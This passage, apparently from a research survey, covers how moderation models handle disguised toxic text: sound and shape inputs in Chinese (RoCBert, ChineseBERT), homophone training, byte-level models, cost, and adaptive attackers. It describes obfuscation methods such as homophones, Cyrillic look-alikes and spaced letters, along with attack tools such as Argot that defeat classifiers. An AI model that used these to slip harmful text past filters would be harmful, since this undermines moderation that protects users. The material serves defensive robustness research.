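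Models can also misread a picture by relying too much on which words are likely to appear in it. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional text-recognition systems on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters on the page, the transcriptions from all five models moved further from the displayed text than those from either traditional system. Such guessing is a mistake in scholarly transcription, but it could help a moderator if the model turned "b4nana" into "banana". It can just as well replace an unfamiliar insult with a harmless word.

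### Sound and shape in Chinese

Chinese is well suited to testing sound as an extra input, because a program can look up the pronunciation of each character. *ChineseBERT* (2021) added both pronunciation and appearance to a language model. It represents appearance with pictures of each character in several fonts, and pronunciation with pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. It was designed to improve general language understanding, not moderation. For example, pinyin can distinguish two meanings of 乐, which is pronounced "lè" when it means "happy" and "yuè" when it means "music".

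Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RoCBert*, designed a similar model specifically to withstand altered text. Its vector for a character's sound is the sum of the vectors for the letters of its pinyin, and its vector for appearance comes from a 32 × 32 picture. One layer of the network combines them:

new vector = (w₁ × text + w₂ × sound + w₃ × appearance) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Earlier layers process the sentence first, so the three weights can depend on the context.

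The researchers also trained the model on altered sentences, with a method called contrastive learning. For each sentence s and its altered version s′, training reduces the quantity

−log [ e^(sim(s, s′)/τ) ÷ Σ e^(sim(s, t)/τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two sentence vectors are, the sum covers every sentence t in the current training batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.01. The quantity gets smaller when the vectors for a sentence and its altered version move closer together and the vectors for other sentences move away.

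Su and colleagues compared the models on Chinese reviews labeled positive or negative. The program Argot searches for the words that most affect a model's decision and alters them in ways specific to Chinese.

| Model | Sound and appearance | Altered training text | Normal reviews | RoCBert's own alterations | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | No | 91.2% | 58.6% | 46.7% |
| ChineseBERT | Yes | No | 91.0% | 60.1% | 47.8% |
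| RoCBert | Yes | Yes | 91.5% | 81.6% | 68.4% |

Adding sound and appearance raised accuracy against Argot by only about one point. Adding contrastive training, along with other changes, raised it by another 21 points. This fits Eger and colleagues' finding that visual information helps little until a model has been trained on altered text. The table doesn't include a model with the same training but no sound or appearance, so we can't tell from it how much those inputs contributed to RoCBert's accuracy. Su and colleagues conclude from their own tests that meaning, sound and appearance all matter.

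The researchers also tested the models on real messages from an online chat platform. They labeled 50,000 messages and found about 2,000 toxic ones, 90% of which had altered wording. RoCBert performed best at detecting them. But the harmless half of the test was a random sample of the other messages, in which altered wording was probably much rarer. A model could therefore do well by treating strange text as toxic, which would wrongly flag people who respell words for fun.

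*MMBERT* (2025) used speech alongside text and images to detect disguised Chinese hate speech. It combines the three with a mixture of experts, in which a small network sets how much each of several specialized parts contributes. It outperformed earlier BERT-based models, particularly on disguised messages.

### Learning sound from examples

A model can also learn which characters sound alike without a separate input for sound. In *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 sentences from an existing collection, about half offensive and half harmless, and replaced words in both kinds with alternatives suggested by Google's Chinese typing software. Most replacements sound like the original, but some come from a typing method based on a character's shape. The researchers also rearranged some sentences and used a program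 to discard versions whose meaning had changed too much.

They trained models to give each altered sentence the same label as its original. The table gives accuracy before and after this extra training.

| Model | Normal text, before | Normal text, after | Altered text, before | Altered text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% | 82.1% | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
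| BERT | 81.5% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 83.7% |

Before the extra training, altered words lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. The Qwen models' large gains must therefore come mostly from becoming better classifiers in general. An experiment that removed parts of the training data supports this. Without the sound-alike replacements, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 80.2% on altered text, so more than half of its 13.5-point gain didn't depend on them. Leaving out the check on meaning lowered accuracy more, to 74.9%.

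A test on ToxiCloakCN gives better evidence that the models learned something about sound, because another team, Xiao and colleagues, made that collection's replacements with a different program. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score rose from 0.624 to 0.725 on the sound-alikes but only from 0.693 to 0.701 on the originals.

The effect on false alarms is uncertain. The two Qwen models' reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if the class being scored made up about 40% of the test sentences before the extra training and 60% after, although the test was the same. Perhaps the scores describe the offensive sentences in one case and the harmless ones in the other. If so, Qwen2.5-7B's false negative rate on altered text fell from 34% to 12%, and its false positive rate from 24% to 16%.

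A list of pronunciations can also help without any training. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a method in which a program first searches a message for strings that sound like an entry in a list of toxic words. On a forum that banned "生日" ("birthday"), for example, the program would flag "声日", which sounds the same. Because innocent words often sound like banned ones, a language model then uses the rest of the sentence to judge whether the writer probably meant the toxic word, and restores it if so. The method can't find an insult that isn't on the list, whereas adding pinyin to the prompt, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-4o, needs no such list.

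### Why sound is harder in English

A program processing English can't look up the pronunciation of "bunanna", because no dictionary contains it. It has to work out the sound from the letters, so altered spelling can also make it get the sound wrong. If it can't pronounce "b4nana", its output won't help the classifier. In Eger and colleagues' spelling-to-sound task, replacing 10% of characters with look-alikes lowered performance by 40%, the largest drop among their tasks.

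One solution is a rough code that treats similar characters alike, as the program ANTHRO does. This makes the sound input depend on a list of look-alike characters, which can go out of date. Rough codes also give many unrelated words the same code, so the classifier needs context to tell them apart.

### Bytes and single characters

A third approach uses smaller units of text. A character-level model receives one character at a time. A byte-level model receives the numbers from 0 to 255 that a computer uses to store the text.

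| Spelling | Bytes |
|---|---|
| banana | 98 97 110 97 110 97 |
| b4nana | 98 **52** 110 97 110 97 |
| bаnana (the first "а" is Cyrillic) | 98 **208 176** 110 97 110 97 |

Both altered versions keep the bytes of the other five letters, whereas a tokenizer might have split the whole word into different pieces. But the byte value of "4", which is 52, doesn't indicate that "4" looks like "A", so a byte-level model has to learn the resemblance from examples. "Cocoa" can also be imitated in Cyrillic letters as "сосоа", which shares no bytes with "cocoa".

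Tao and colleagues gave the same additional training to a character-level model, CANINE, and three models that use tokens. When 10% of characters changed, CANINE kept 70% of its normal score for judging similarity of meaning, while the others kept 49 to 55%. When whole words were missing, all four kept between 85 and 90%. CANINE's advantage only with altered characters is consistent with the tokenizer being the cause, but the four models had also learned from different data before this training.

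Token size matters even in ordinary models. Altıntaş and colleagues found that typing errors tend to disrupt tokenizers that keep whole words together more than those that use smaller pieces.

*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) tested whether training on altered text could close the gap. The researchers converted Llama 3.2 3B, a three-billion-parameter model, into byte-level versions, then trained all of them on altered questions about everyday situations. Afterward, the overall scores of the original and two byte-level versions were about a point apart, and the highest was 69.93.

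For most alterations, training on examples helped a token-based model about as much as switching to bytes. The exception was spaced-out letters, as in "b a n a n a", which the model couldn't learn to put back together from examples. The original model stayed at 46.59 even after ten passes through the training data, while a byte-level version improved from 48.78 to 56.07.

Neither of these comparisons with byte- or character-level models measured the detection of harmful text. Their scores also don't separate misses from false alarms.

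### Computing cost

Splitting a message into smaller units gives the model a longer sequence to process. Hu and colleagues measured how many characters fit into one of their picture patches and how many tokens the same text needs. The next table uses their figures for English with GPT-2's tokenizer.

| Input | Units for 1,000 characters | Comparisons, relative to tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 264 | 1 |
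| Picture patches | 629 | 5.7 |
| Bytes | 1,000 | 14.3 |

The last column applies to attention, the part of a network that compares every unit with the others, so its computation grows roughly with the square of the length. Computation in other parts grows only in proportion to the length, and some byte-level models reduce it by grouping bytes internally. Total computation therefore usually rises by a factor of less than 14, especially for short chat messages.

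*Byte Language Models* (2026) compared byte-level and token-based models at many sizes. The byte-level models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but worse than those trained with the same amount of computing. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) also describes byte-level models as consistently less efficient to train. A developer with a fixed budget would have to accept somewhat worse performance on normal text to get better performance on altered text.

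Adding sound and appearance to a token-based model takes less computation. RoCBert combines them in a single layer, which adds little work, and a program can draw the characters in advance and store the results. Turning every message into an image and giving it to a large vision-language model would take more computation, but an operator could do this only for messages with unusual characters.

### Writers who know the defense

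In an adaptive test, the tester would choose alterations knowing which representations the classifier receives. The table shows how close the main studies came to this and whether they tested detection of harmful text.

| Study | Extra information | Harmful text | How the researchers obtained the alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eger and colleagues | Appearance | Yes | Random look-alikes |
| Su and colleagues | Sound and appearance | Yes | Real messages; for reviews, also a search for weak points |
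| Wu and colleagues | Sound-alike examples | Yes | Typing software and another team's collection |
| Hu and colleagues | Pixels | No | Random look-alikes |
| Tao and colleagues | Single characters | No | Random changes |

None of these tests was fully adaptive. Eger and colleagues avoided altering the test text with the same picture vectors that their defense used, because they considered an opponent with that much knowledge very unrealistic. But users can adapt to a filter without understanding how it works. The Roblox players learned what theirs allowed by trying one variant after another.

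Su and colleagues came closest to testing RoCBert against an attack tailored to it. They used Argot, which chooses words according to their effect on the model but wasn't designed to defeat RoCBert's combination of text, sound and appearance. RoCBert's accuracy still fell from 91.5% on normal reviews to 68.4%.

If a classifier can use a word's letters, sound and appearance as well as people can, multi-view input should make it harder for writers to adapt, because a spelling that spoils all three at once will usually confuse human readers too. But the pixel models failed on pictures that looked almost unchanged, and the vision-language models missed shaded words that nearly everyone could read. A writer may therefore only need to alter a word enough to confuse the software, while people can still read it.
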